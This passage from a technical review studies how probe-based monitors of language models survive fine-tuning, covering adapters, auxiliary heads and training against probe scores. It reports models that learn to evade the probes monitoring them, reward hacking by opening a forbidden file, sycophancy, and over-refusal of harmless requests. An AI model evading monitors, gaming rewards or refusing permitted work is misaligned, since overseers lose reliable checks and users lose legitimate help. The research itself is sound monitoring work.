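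Obeso and colleagues measured detection on text that the original models had written without adapters. Their AUROCs therefore show how well the adapted model reads the original model's text, which is what a side branch does. A developer could run the same adapters in a separate pass and expect the same detection with no change to the text, though this means processing everything twice. Detection during writing might differ, especially with a weak anchor, because the adapted model then writes different text.

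### Models with a required behaviour

Obeso and colleagues started from general instruction-tuned models and didn't test refusals or any narrow skill added later. The closest later work, *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026), changes behaviour far more. It trains adapters and a small nonlinear detector to find statements that the supplied documents don't support. It adds a language-modelling loss but no KL anchor to keep the model's outputs close to its earlier ones.

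On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the training raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported tokens from 0.789 to 0.896. It also cut the share of answers with unsupported statements from 57% to 13% and raised the share of questions the model declined from 23% to 45%. Declining more often was an improvement in this test because half the questions had no answer in the documents, but a company that had tuned a model to attempt every question would lose that required behaviour. Scores for language quality and relevance stayed above 98%, so they would not have revealed the change. On Qwen3-4B, the share of declined questions barely changed, rising from 45% to 47%. Ridder and colleagues did not monitor other benchmarks.

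They also tested a KL-anchored probe like the one Obeso and colleagues built. On three question-answering datasets, it scored between 0.70 and 0.76 on individual tokens, while their own detector scored between 0.77 and 0.93. This gap is weak evidence about the anchor, because the KL-anchored probe had learned to spot conflicts with facts about the world rather than with a supplied document. Neither study shows that a KL anchor preserves a specific behaviour such as the legal-advice refusals. Since the anchor worked on general chat, it would probably preserve such a behaviour if the anchor set contained the right prompts, but a developer would have to test this.

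### Choosing a design

No study has compared these designs on the same model and property, so the detection column in the table draws on separate experiments.

| Design | Detection | Change to the text | Added time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained last layer | Similar to a classifier with 25% overhead | None | One layer, plus the appended question | One layer's weights and cache |
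| Ordinary adapter, on only for monitoring | Slightly better than an activated adapter on jailbreaks | None | A second pass over the conversation | Small weights, second full cache |
| Activated adapter | Slightly worse than an ordinary adapter on jailbreaks | None | The trigger and a short verdict | Small weights, very little cache |
| Adapter on during writing, with KL anchor | About 0.04 AUROC above a linear probe | Small on average, unknown outside the anchor set | Almost none | Small weights |

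For a model with a strict required behaviour, a side branch is usually the better choice because it removes the risk that adapters will change the generated text. Activated adapters avoid most of the side branch's extra computation when one verdict per prompt or answer is enough. They are less suited to token-by-token monitoring because each new check needs a new trigger. Adapters that stay on make most sense for long answers that need a score on every token, when a second pass is impractical and the developer can test the required behaviour thoroughly.

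Even then, the gain may be too small for the intended use. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and say it didn't know whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%, but the model attempted only 19% of questions instead of 76%, so it gave fewer than half as many correct answers.

Any of these monitors may also need retraining when the model changes again. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on early pretraining checkpoints to estimate whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on later checkpoints. On questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong, these adapters did worse than adapters trained on the later checkpoints, even where results on the full set of questions looked good. Training one adapter on several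 checkpoints helped. Pretraining changes a model's knowledge more than most fine-tuning does, but after any update it is still useful to test the monitor on examples where the old and new models behave differently, because a good average can come entirely from examples where they behave the same.

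## Training a model to keep chosen information readable

Refitting, realignment and side branches all depend on information the fine-tuned model already holds. If that information is missing from the layer a probe reads, or too weak for the probe to use, the developer can train the model to keep it there. Developers usually do this with an auxiliary head, a small predictor trained together with the model so that its errors update both sets of weights. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto tests a simple version called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors).

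### How RECAP works

A developer using RECAP takes five steps:

1. Choose the targets, meaning the facts that should stay readable. Their correct values must come from outside the model, for example from the text itself or from human labels.
2. Attach linear heads that predict the targets from the activations at one layer.
3. Train the model and the heads together to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$. The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, the second is the heads' loss, and $w$ sets how much the heads count.
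4. Discard the heads.
5. Fit new probes on the trained model's activations and test them on held-out text.

The third step changes the model because gradients from the heads pass back into it. Suppose a head computes $s = v \cdot h + a$ from the activation $h$, and its probability $\sigma(s)$ should match a label $y$, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if not. The gradient of its logistic loss with respect to the activation is $(\sigma(s) - y)\,v$, and training moves the activation in the opposite direction. If the head gives a true fact a probability of 0.3, the activation moves along $v$ with strength 0.7. If it gives a false fact the same probability, the activation moves the other way with strength 0.3. Over many examples, the layers below the head learn to place activations for true and false facts further apart along $v$. The layers above get no gradient from the head, but training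 on the language-modelling loss adapts them to their changed input.

The heads train on the true answers, so this training never rewards a model for making harmful text look benign. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* covers the riskier case, where training pushes a probe's score down.

### Synthetic stories

Dingeto first tried RECAP on the small story models from the realignment experiments. Each story has slots for a name, a place and an object before the point where the probes read the activation, and slots for an activity and an ending after it. With RECAP, new probes recovered the targeted slots perfectly in all five runs, three on these stories and two on a second template about a marketplace. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

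The later slots are a control, because an activation can't hold a word the model has not yet seen. The heads recovered nothing from those slots in any run.

Dingeto also used the probes to check a second model, which described the story model's activations in words. When this second model described an ordinary story model, 733 of its 1,200 claims about names, places and objects were false. The probes flagged a claim only if they predicted a different answer with more than 90% confidence. They caught 27 of the false claims, with no false alarms, because most of the information was too faint to read confidently. When the second model described the RECAP model, all 1,200 claims were true, and the probes could confirm them all. This comparison comes from a single run.

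The stories are an easy test because they contain only a few facts, chosen from short lists, and are very predictable. The models' perplexity on them is 1.3. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, and 1.0 would mean perfect prediction.

### Pythia-160M

Dingeto then tried RECAP on real text with Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters that had already finished pretraining. This tests whether a developer can add readability after pretraining, but not whether they can add it to a fine-tuned model. Dingeto trained the model on another 500 million tokens, with the heads at layer 6. Some heads predicted whether each of a set of common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Another predicted which of those words stood eight tokens back. Dingeto also trained a control model without heads on the same text in the same order.

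The table shows how well new probes detected whether a word had occurred and how much worse each model predicted held-out text than the control did. "Balanced" means corrected for rare words.

| Training | Probe AUROC | Added loss (nats) | Added perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.77–0.80 | – | – |
| 8 words, unbalanced, $w = 1.0$ | 1.00 | 0.047 | 5% |
| 64 words, unbalanced, $w = 1.0$ | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 | 7% |
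| 64 words, balanced, $w = 0.1$ | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 512 words, balanced, $w = 1.0$ | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 | 15–22% |

The balanced 64-word result is the most encouraging. The 95% interval for the change in loss, from three pairs of runs, is −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so the true effect on perplexity could be anything from a 1.5% decrease to a 3.5% increase. In one such model, new probes also identified the word eight tokens back with 99% accuracy, compared with 12% in the control.

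Single runs vary too much to rank small increases in the model's loss. With 64 words and the unbalanced loss, Dingeto measured an increase of 0.064 nats at $w = 1.0$, 0.027 at 0.3, 0.052 at 0.1 and −0.003 at 0.03. A smaller weight should not normally raise the model's loss more, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 nats may be noise.

The drop in performance from tracking 512 words is too large to be noise. Each activation has only 768 entries, so 512 targets may take up space the model needs for predicting text. But the 512-word runs also gave the heads ten times as much weight as the balanced 64-word runs did, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. A developer who wants to monitor harmfulness and a few other properties needs far fewer than 64 targets, though whether a word occurred is a much simpler fact than whether a request is harmful.

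The choice of layer made little difference. A linear head at layer 9 raised the AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.98, with a penalty of about 0.01 nats. A nonlinear head at layer 6 matched the linear one's AUROC but had a penalty of 0.09 nats, so the extra flexibility brought no benefit in that single run.

### Why the heads' own results are not evidence

In another run, Dingeto targeted 512 words without the correction for rare words. The heads' training loss fell as expected, but tests with new probes showed that the training had made nothing readable.

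This is because most of the words were rare. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of 64-token windows. A head that always answers "absent" is right 99% of the time. A head that always gives the word a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for one that always gives 0.5. The loss can therefore fall by 92% without the head learning to distinguish between windows, and in that case training does not push the model to store anything.

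The correction multiplies the loss on positive examples by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a maximum of 100. For the same word, always answering 0.01 then gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.4 for always answering 0.5, so the shortcut no longer works. With this change, the AUROC for the 512 words rose to 0.97–0.99. Harmful requests are also rare, so a developer who trains heads on realistic traffic would face the same problem.

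Even if the head has a high AUROC, a probe fitted later may not do as well. The head and the model adapt to each other during training, and the head sees far more examples than a developer is likely to have when fitting the later probe. A new probe, fitted on a limited set of labels and tested on other text, is much closer to what the developer will deploy.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct to produce extra internal vectors before answering questions about images. An auxiliary loss pulled these vectors towards a representation of the relevant part of the image. Across five versions of the training, a closer match went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. The correlation rests mostly on the two versions that matched best, which scored 57% on a visual search test while the other three scored about 70%, but the results still show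 that a model can do well on an auxiliary loss and be much less accurate.

### An objective that removed information

RECAP needs someone to choose the targets and supply the answers. Dingeto also tested an objective that avoids this by training the model to make its activations easy to reconstruct. One model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and the training pulls the original activation towards the rebuilt one. At every strength Dingeto tried, this objective caused the erasure described earlier.

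For example, suppose an activation has two entries, one for the topic of a story and one for the character's name, and its value is $(2, 1)$. If the description captures only the topic, the activation rebuilt from it is $(2, 0)$ and the squared error is 1. The model can reduce the error to zero by changing its own activation to $(2, 0)$, but this removes the name, so no new probe can recover it from the activation.

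RECAP's external targets rule out this solution, because a head can't correctly predict that a story is about Mia from an activation that no longer distinguishes Mia from the other characters.

### Stored information and used information

RECAP keeps only the information the developer chose readable. To measure this on Pythia, Dingeto had a second model describe each activation, replaced a true word in the description with one absent from the text, and tested whether new probes could tell true words from false ones. For the 64 targeted words, the AUROC was 0.993 with RECAP and 0.729 on the control. For the next 64 words in the ranking, which no head had targeted, it was 0.661 with RECAP and 0.702 on the control. A developer who trains a model to keep harmfulness readable should therefore not expect dishonesty to become readable too.

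In the story models, targeting some slots made the others harder to read, and probe accuracy on those others fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. This did not happen in Pythia, but a developer who already relies on other probes should retest them after training.

Information can also be readable without affecting what the model writes. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the targeted content, the model's behaviour barely changed, with an effect of about 0.003. This is probably because the model doesn't need this copy of the information. If a later layer's computation depends on whether "river" occurred in the last 64 tokens, the layer can attend to the word itself.

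This doesn't matter for some monitors, such as a probe for personal information in a prompt, which has to report only what the prompt contains. But it matters for a dishonesty probe, which should detect whatever leads the model to give a false answer. If training stores a label for dishonesty that isn't used to produce the answer, the probe may work on lies like those in its training data but miss lies that arise in some other way.

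In some models, the output has to depend on readable concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which expresses its activations as a sum of concepts, some of them labelled, before choosing the next token. Changing a concept therefore changes the prediction directly. The design also includes an unlabelled part, so the model can still use information that the labelled concepts leave out. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But its developers built the concepts in during pretraining, so a company cannot add this design to a model it has already fine-tuned.

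Auxiliary heads can also change a model's behaviour by strengthening information that the model uses. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that often failed to follow their instructions. When told to pick up one object, a controller would pick up whichever object it had handled in training. The researchers attached linear heads at three layers to predict which parts of the camera image showed the requested object, trained for 1,024 steps and discarded the heads. Although the new instructions came with no demonstrations of the right movements, one controller's success rate on them rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

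Ji and colleagues found that this controller already held a weak signal for the requested object and a stronger one for the habitual object. Training with the heads made the weak signal about four times as large but barely changed its direction. Amplifying the signal in the original model gave much of the same benefit without any training, raising success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. The controller's later layers were therefore already using this signal, whereas Pythia's seem to make little use of the stored words.

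Before training any heads, a developer could move the fine-tuned model's activations along the original or refitted probe's direction and see whether its answers change. If they do, making the probed property more readable will probably change the model's behaviour too. This is likely with a probe for harmful requests, because a model that refuses such requests has to detect them somehow.

### Does the model keep its required behaviour?

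Dingeto measured RECAP's effect on behaviour mainly through the language-modelling loss on general text. Pythia-160M is a small base model with no fine-tuned task to preserve, so there were no refusals or output formats to test. As with the average KL divergence, a small rise in average loss can hide a large change in a few tokens, such as those that begin a refusal.

The robot experiments include a hidden change of this kind. On tasks where a controller called LingBot-VA had to place an object somewhere new, training with heads cut the share of attempts with a valid grasp from 95.2% to 64.4%. Its success rate on tasks it had learned from demonstrations barely changed, from 78.8% to 78.6%. Ji and colleagues suspect that this model uses the same weights to represent visual input and movement, so training one representation disturbed the other. A different controller gained the most from the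 heads, but its success rate on the original tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%.

The closest 2026 work on language models is the detector for unsupported statements by Ridder and colleagues, who, unlike Dingeto, keep the head and use it as the monitor. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on correct answers without the head. That did not make unsupported tokens easier to detect, and on Llama-3.1-8B it made them harder to detect, so the improvement came from the head's loss and not just from more fine-tuning. Keeping the language-modelling loss reduced detection only slightly. On Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.927 with both losses and 0.931 with the detection loss alone. But the same training also changed the behaviour of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which declined far more questions.

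Some developers add heads to change a model's behaviour. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a linear head to six reasoning models. They trained the head to predict, before the model began to reason, whether a request called for refusal, and discarded it after training. On one seven-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on a standard test, while its reasoning scores stayed close to the original's. Their training also taught refusals directly, so the head is not the only cause. But a head for harmfulness is similar enough to theirs that a developer should expect it to affect refusals, including refusals of harmless requests.

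Post-training can also make a model easier to probe without any heads. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) sample several responses to each prompt, each with reasoning and an answer. They reward reasoning that makes its own answer more likely than the sampled reasoning does on average. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the reward is $\log(0.8/0.4) \approx 0.69$, divided by the length of the answer. The method needs no labels and encourages the model to write reasoning that determines the answer.

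This training helped linear probes predict whether a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would write something unsafe. On the HarmBench test, balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%, and the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. On SORRY-Bench, balanced accuracy rose from 68.5% to 73.6% while the unsafe share barely changed, so the probes can improve without a large change in safety. Part of the gain may come from the new reasoning determining the answer more firmly, which makes the answer easier to predict from any source.

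Anwar and colleagues also penalise changes in the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning. The penalty doesn't control which reasoning the model writes, so the model can still write different reasoning and therefore reach different answers. A model with a required output format or refusal policy would need the same before-and-after tests as one trained with heads.

A developer using RECAP on a fine-tuned model should also change its first loss term, the language-modelling loss. When computed on general text, this loss trains the model to predict that text, which could gradually undo the fine-tuning. The developer could compute it on the original fine-tuning examples instead, or replace it with the KL anchor to the fine-tuned model described earlier. Any later fine-tuning should include the heads, because Dingeto found that the added readability fades without them.

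## Training behaviour with a probe's score and keeping the probe usable

Some developers teach the required behaviour with a probe's score, training the model until its answers score low for harmfulness or dishonesty, whereas RECAP trains heads on the true answers. The probe's score may fall because the model behaves better, or only because the probe has stopped working, so a developer who wants to keep using the probe as a monitor has to find out which.

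### How the score enters training

If the score is part of the loss, gradients flow back through the probe and change the activations it reads. If the score is a reward, no gradient flows through the probe, and the score only determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of an answer the model has written. A developer can also use the score to label preferences, which likewise sends no gradient through the probe. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the probe ranks them, and training favours the lowest-scoring answer over the highest-scoring one.

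Fel and colleagues show the difference by splitting the gradient of the average score into two terms. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the answer $\tau$, and let $s_\theta(\tau)$ be the probe's score for that answer. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

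When training lowers the average score, the first term makes high-scoring answers rarer, and the second lowers an answer's score without changing its text. Training with the score as a reward uses only the first term.

Suppose a model writes a harmful answer half the time and a harmless one otherwise. The probe scores the harmful answer 3 and the harmless one −1, so the average score is 1. Training can lower the average to −0.6 by cutting the harmful answer's probability to 10%. It can also reach −0.6 by lowering the harmful answer's score to −0.2. The model is then as harmful as before, but a probe with its threshold at zero no longer flags either answer.

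Backpropagating through the probe's score often changes the model's text, because later layers compute the next token from the altered activations, but the loss doesn't require that change. Using the score as a reward doesn't guarantee that the probe will keep working, since any weight update can shift the activations as a side effect. With either method, the model can learn to evade the probe used to train it.

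The developer also has to choose whether to keep the probe fixed or update it as the model changes, and which model's activations it should read. One option is to run the new model's answers through a frozen copy of the starting model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Training doesn't change the copy, so it can lower the probe's score only by changing the text of the answers.

### An early test on toxicity

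In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both preference labels and gradients on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They fitted linear probes on 500 of the model's replies to toxic online comments, using labels from a separate text classifier.

In the preference method, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the best and worst. Training on these pairs cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%. When the text classifier picked the pairs instead, the share fell to 11%. The test used only 100 prompts, so the difference between using the probe and the classifier was three replies.

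The probe used to choose the pairs still had an AUROC of 0.977 after training, and refitted probes reached 0.926. Surprisingly, refitted probes reached only 0.770 after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to preserve what the probe reads. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because in both cases the model is trained only on which reply won. Chance is a more likely explanation, since they ran each experiment once and the refitted probes did worse than older probes kept out of training (0.866), which suggests too little data for a good refit. Fel and colleagues later trained two larger models on preferences from a text judge, and the original harmfulness probe kept an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87.

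For the gradient method, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves and added a fixed probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without the penalty, and refitted probes reached 0.973. The probe remained usable, but this was a mild test because the penalty had barely changed the model's behaviour.

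### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes much stronger training, in which gradients pass through the probe's score. In the harmfulness experiments, Libon and colleagues used two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers never trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. In the honesty experiments, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

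At each step, the model writes answers to eight prompts of each class, and the probe scores every token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\,1+s_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}),$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The second term is a KL anchor to the starting model, which they compute on ordinary instruction-following exchanges. Only a LoRA adapter changes, over 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

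They compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read nonlinear features. The set flags a token if any of its probes does. In the fixed version, the probes never change. In the updated version, the changed model rereads the same 1,500 labelled answers after every step, and the probes continue training on the new activations, so updating needs no new labels. A third version discards the probes after every step and fits new ones.

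With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The table shows scores on 40 held-out harmful prompts. The scores measure how much an answer helps with the request, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Fixed nonlinear set | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
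| Updated nonlinear set | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nonlinear set refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Preference training on 750 labelled pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

By this measure, the best probe-trained version is slightly less harmful than Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals intact, which scores 0.09. The nonlinear set did better than the linear probe when both continued from their previous weights, but on Llama the linear probe did better when both started afresh each time. With 40 prompts, the advantage of updating is much more certain than which of the two is better.

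In the honesty test, MASK, a model states its belief in reply to a plain question, then answers under pressure to say something else. The second answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. Training with updated probes raised the share of honest answers from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear set and 0.75 with a set of 16 linear probes. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Libon and colleagues picked the best training step using the same 100 prompts. The training examples came from a different dataset, in which models had instructions to deceive, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of lie.

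### What the trained models write

A probe's score can mark an answer as bad without specifying what a good one would be. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. The models often reinterpreted the request as a benign one or gave an answer that looked compliant but contained nothing usable. A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as a single repeated sentence or a numbered list with no entries.

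The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, describes the same tendency more favourably. It mentions responses that reinterpret the request as harmless or cheerfully change the subject, but not broken text. All of these responses, like the "bomb dish" recipe, get a low harmfulness score without clearly declining the request.

The models refused at most 6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, but other behaviour may have suffered. With the updated linear probe, Mistral's instruction-following score fell 13%, from 0.45 to 0.39, while its mathematics score rose from 0.39 to 0.43. The average score therefore stayed within the 5% loss that Libon and colleagues allowed. Each benchmark had only 100 to 285 questions, so these changes may be partly noise.

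The honesty runs produced no such broken text. When a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen model invented whistleblowers and memos, while a trained version objected that the animal was real. When asked for a social media post arguing that the Earth is flat, a trained version wrote one debunking the idea. This counts as an improvement on MASK, but a debating club that uses the model to argue the weaker side would lose the behaviour it needs.

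The training was also fragile. When Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of the less harmful Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, all four lost their safety. The harmfulness score of the one trained with the updated nonlinear set rose from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose developers had taught it to refuse in the usual way, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the probe training made only a small change to a harmful model, and further training easily overrode it. A developer who uses this method should therefore do any other fine-tuning first and repeat the safety tests after every later update.

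### Two meanings of "still monitorable"

Libon and colleagues conclude that their method preserves monitoring with refitted probes. For harmfulness, new linear probes on the selected models reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. These results are from the best layer of each model, which may not be the layer an existing monitor reads. The updated probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so a developer still using the original probe would have good reason to doubt its scores.

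Fel and colleagues tested the original harmfulness probe on the same two models. When training passed gradients through the probe's score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or changed with the model. Refitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When training used the same probe's score only as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

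To isolate the effect of the gradient, they then started from a harmfulness loss that reaches the model only through its token probabilities, and added the penalty on the probe's score. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15, to 0.67, and on Llama it fell by 0.10, to 0.74. After 400 updates on Mistral with gradients through the score, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, worse than guessing. Refitted probes still worked.

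The same pattern appeared in an experiment on reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file the model was told not to open. The table compares the two experiments, using AUROC for harmfulness and balanced accuracy for opening the file.

| Property | Original probe before training | Original after gradients | Original after reward | Refitted after gradients |
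|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

So the two papers agree about what happens to the activations. On this evidence, a developer who can refit the probe after training could use either method. Someone who relies on a probe and can't refit it should avoid sending gradients through it. Even when used only as a reward, the probe can lose some of its accuracy, as the second row shows.

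Moving the original monitor to another layer does not reliably keep it accurate. Fel and colleagues applied the harmfulness penalty at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards because the penalty's gradients pass through all the earlier layers.

Both papers test the probes mostly on text that the trained model didn't write, such as harmful answers from a public dataset or answers from the model before training. The results show that the trained model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text when it reads such text, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the model still gives when monitoring it in use. Good results on one kind of dishonesty also don't carry over to another. When Libon and colleagues tested refitted dishonesty probes on MASK, the best AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

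### What rewards cost in behaviour

The reward method of Fel and colleagues also made models less harmful than gradients did. Their strongest version scores text with a frozen copy of the starting model, using the direction between average harmful and average safe activations. Each token's penalty includes the scores of the tokens after it, with later scores counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k s_{t+k}.$$

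If three tokens score 0, 0 and 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, their penalties are 1.62, 1.8 and 2. Training therefore also makes the harmless-looking opening of a harmful answer less likely.

On 100 harmful prompts, this reward cut harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 on both models. In the same tests, the gradient method of Libon and colleagues cut it to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. These results come from one training run per setting, and the settings for the two methods were chosen from different ranges.

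The reward-trained models also refused more harmless requests. On safe XSTest prompts not used to choose the checkpoints, Mistral answered 67%, down from 91% before training, and Llama answered 81%, down from 89%. When trained with gradients through a probe, they answered 91% and 86% respectively. Fel and colleagues had accepted any checkpoint that answered at least 80% of a different set of safe prompts, and the Mistral model only just met that threshold. General benchmark scores barely changed.

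Longer training made the answers worse. The models began to write long moralising passages or repeat refusals, which score low for harmfulness. The frozen copy can't drift, but the trained model can still learn to produce useless text that the frozen copy scores well. A developer therefore has to measure the required behaviour throughout training and stop when it declines, even if the score is still improving.

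### Reward hacking and sycophancy

In the experiment with the forbidden file, the required behaviour was to solve the puzzle without cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a probe penalty from each attempt's reward. At full strength, the penalty was 0.4 for every standard deviation by which an attempt's highest probe score exceeded the average for attempts at the same puzzle. A cheating attempt with a reward of 1 and a score two standard deviations above average would have its reward reduced to 0.2.

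With this penalty, cheating almost vanished and honest solutions rose to 96–98%, whether or not gradients passed through the score. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect, so the result depended on what the probe detected. Discarding attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

"Honest" here means only that the model didn't open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt, so a model could reach a perfect score by learning that pattern. A transfer test on chess puzzles, which also came with a forbidden solution file, is more convincing. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% honestly. After probe-guided training on the number puzzles alone, models opened it in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved 48% to 71% honestly.

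Sycophancy required a different approach. Training OLMo 3, an openly documented model, on preference data makes it more sycophantic. It more often changes its answer to a factual question after a user challenges that answer. Yet a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic, and removing suspicious pairs helped little. Penalising the probe's score on individual answers had no clear benefit either.

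Fel and colleagues instead penalised how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction $v$. If $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer and $h$ is the activation, the penalty is the average of

$$\big[(\nabla_h m \cdot v)(h \cdot v)\big]^2.$$

It is zero if the margin doesn't respond to movement along $v$ or the activation has no component along $v$. With the right strength, the method kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and retained almost all of the benchmark gains. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

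The original sycophancy direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe scored perfectly. This drop is much smaller than in the harmfulness experiments, although gradients again passed through the model's activations. That is probably because the penalty mainly discourages the model from using sycophancy to choose between answers, rather than pushing every answer's score below a threshold. Whether gradients ruin a probe seems to depend on what the loss requires of the activations.

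### The dispute over training on internals

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The objection is that developers need a way to check a model that they haven't also used to train it. If they train on a probe's score and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they can no longer use the probe to tell whether it has stopped or continued in a form the probe can't detect. On this view, developers should use probes only to test models.

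The argument became more heated when Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, announced plans for "intentional design", its term for using interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each training example. Critics feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to leading AI developers, who would adopt anything useful unless someone had already proved it harmful. They argued that those who want to use the method should bear the burden of proof.

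Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defended research on these methods in 2026. He argued that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether training on internal measures is more dangerous than training on text-based ones is an empirical question. He said internal signals might help with goals that are hard to judge from text, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. He did not claim that companies should already use these methods in their most advanced models. He also pointed out that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

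In the experiments by Libon et al., the loss from the fixed probes reached zero while the harmful behaviour remained, as critics predict. But probes refitted afterwards could still detect the information, so in these runs the training had not destroyed the means of checking. Libon et al. and Fel et al. both conclude that a blanket ban is unjustified and that the risks need more study.

Critics and supporters disagree partly about whether refitting the probe is good enough. Refitting works well for harmful requests, because their labels carry over from one model to the next. For hidden dishonesty, a developer may have no labelled examples from the trained model and could fail to notice that the original probe has stopped working. The critics' case is strongest for dishonesty, because text-based checks are also weakest at detecting it.

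It is also unclear whether updating probes during training makes the damage worse. Nanda suspected it would, because a model trained against one probe after another might end up hard to probe at all. Libon and colleagues mostly didn't see this in their 50-step runs, although some later layers became harder to read when they fitted new probes from scratch each time. In a more worrying toy experiment, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed a feature's linear direction from a small network while it trained. When they updated the direction every ten steps or fewer, linear probes could no longer read the feature, though the network still used it and a nonlinear probe read it almost perfectly. Removing a direction is harsher than penalising a score, so the result may not apply to large language models, but it is a reason to test nonlinear probes after long training with frequent updates.

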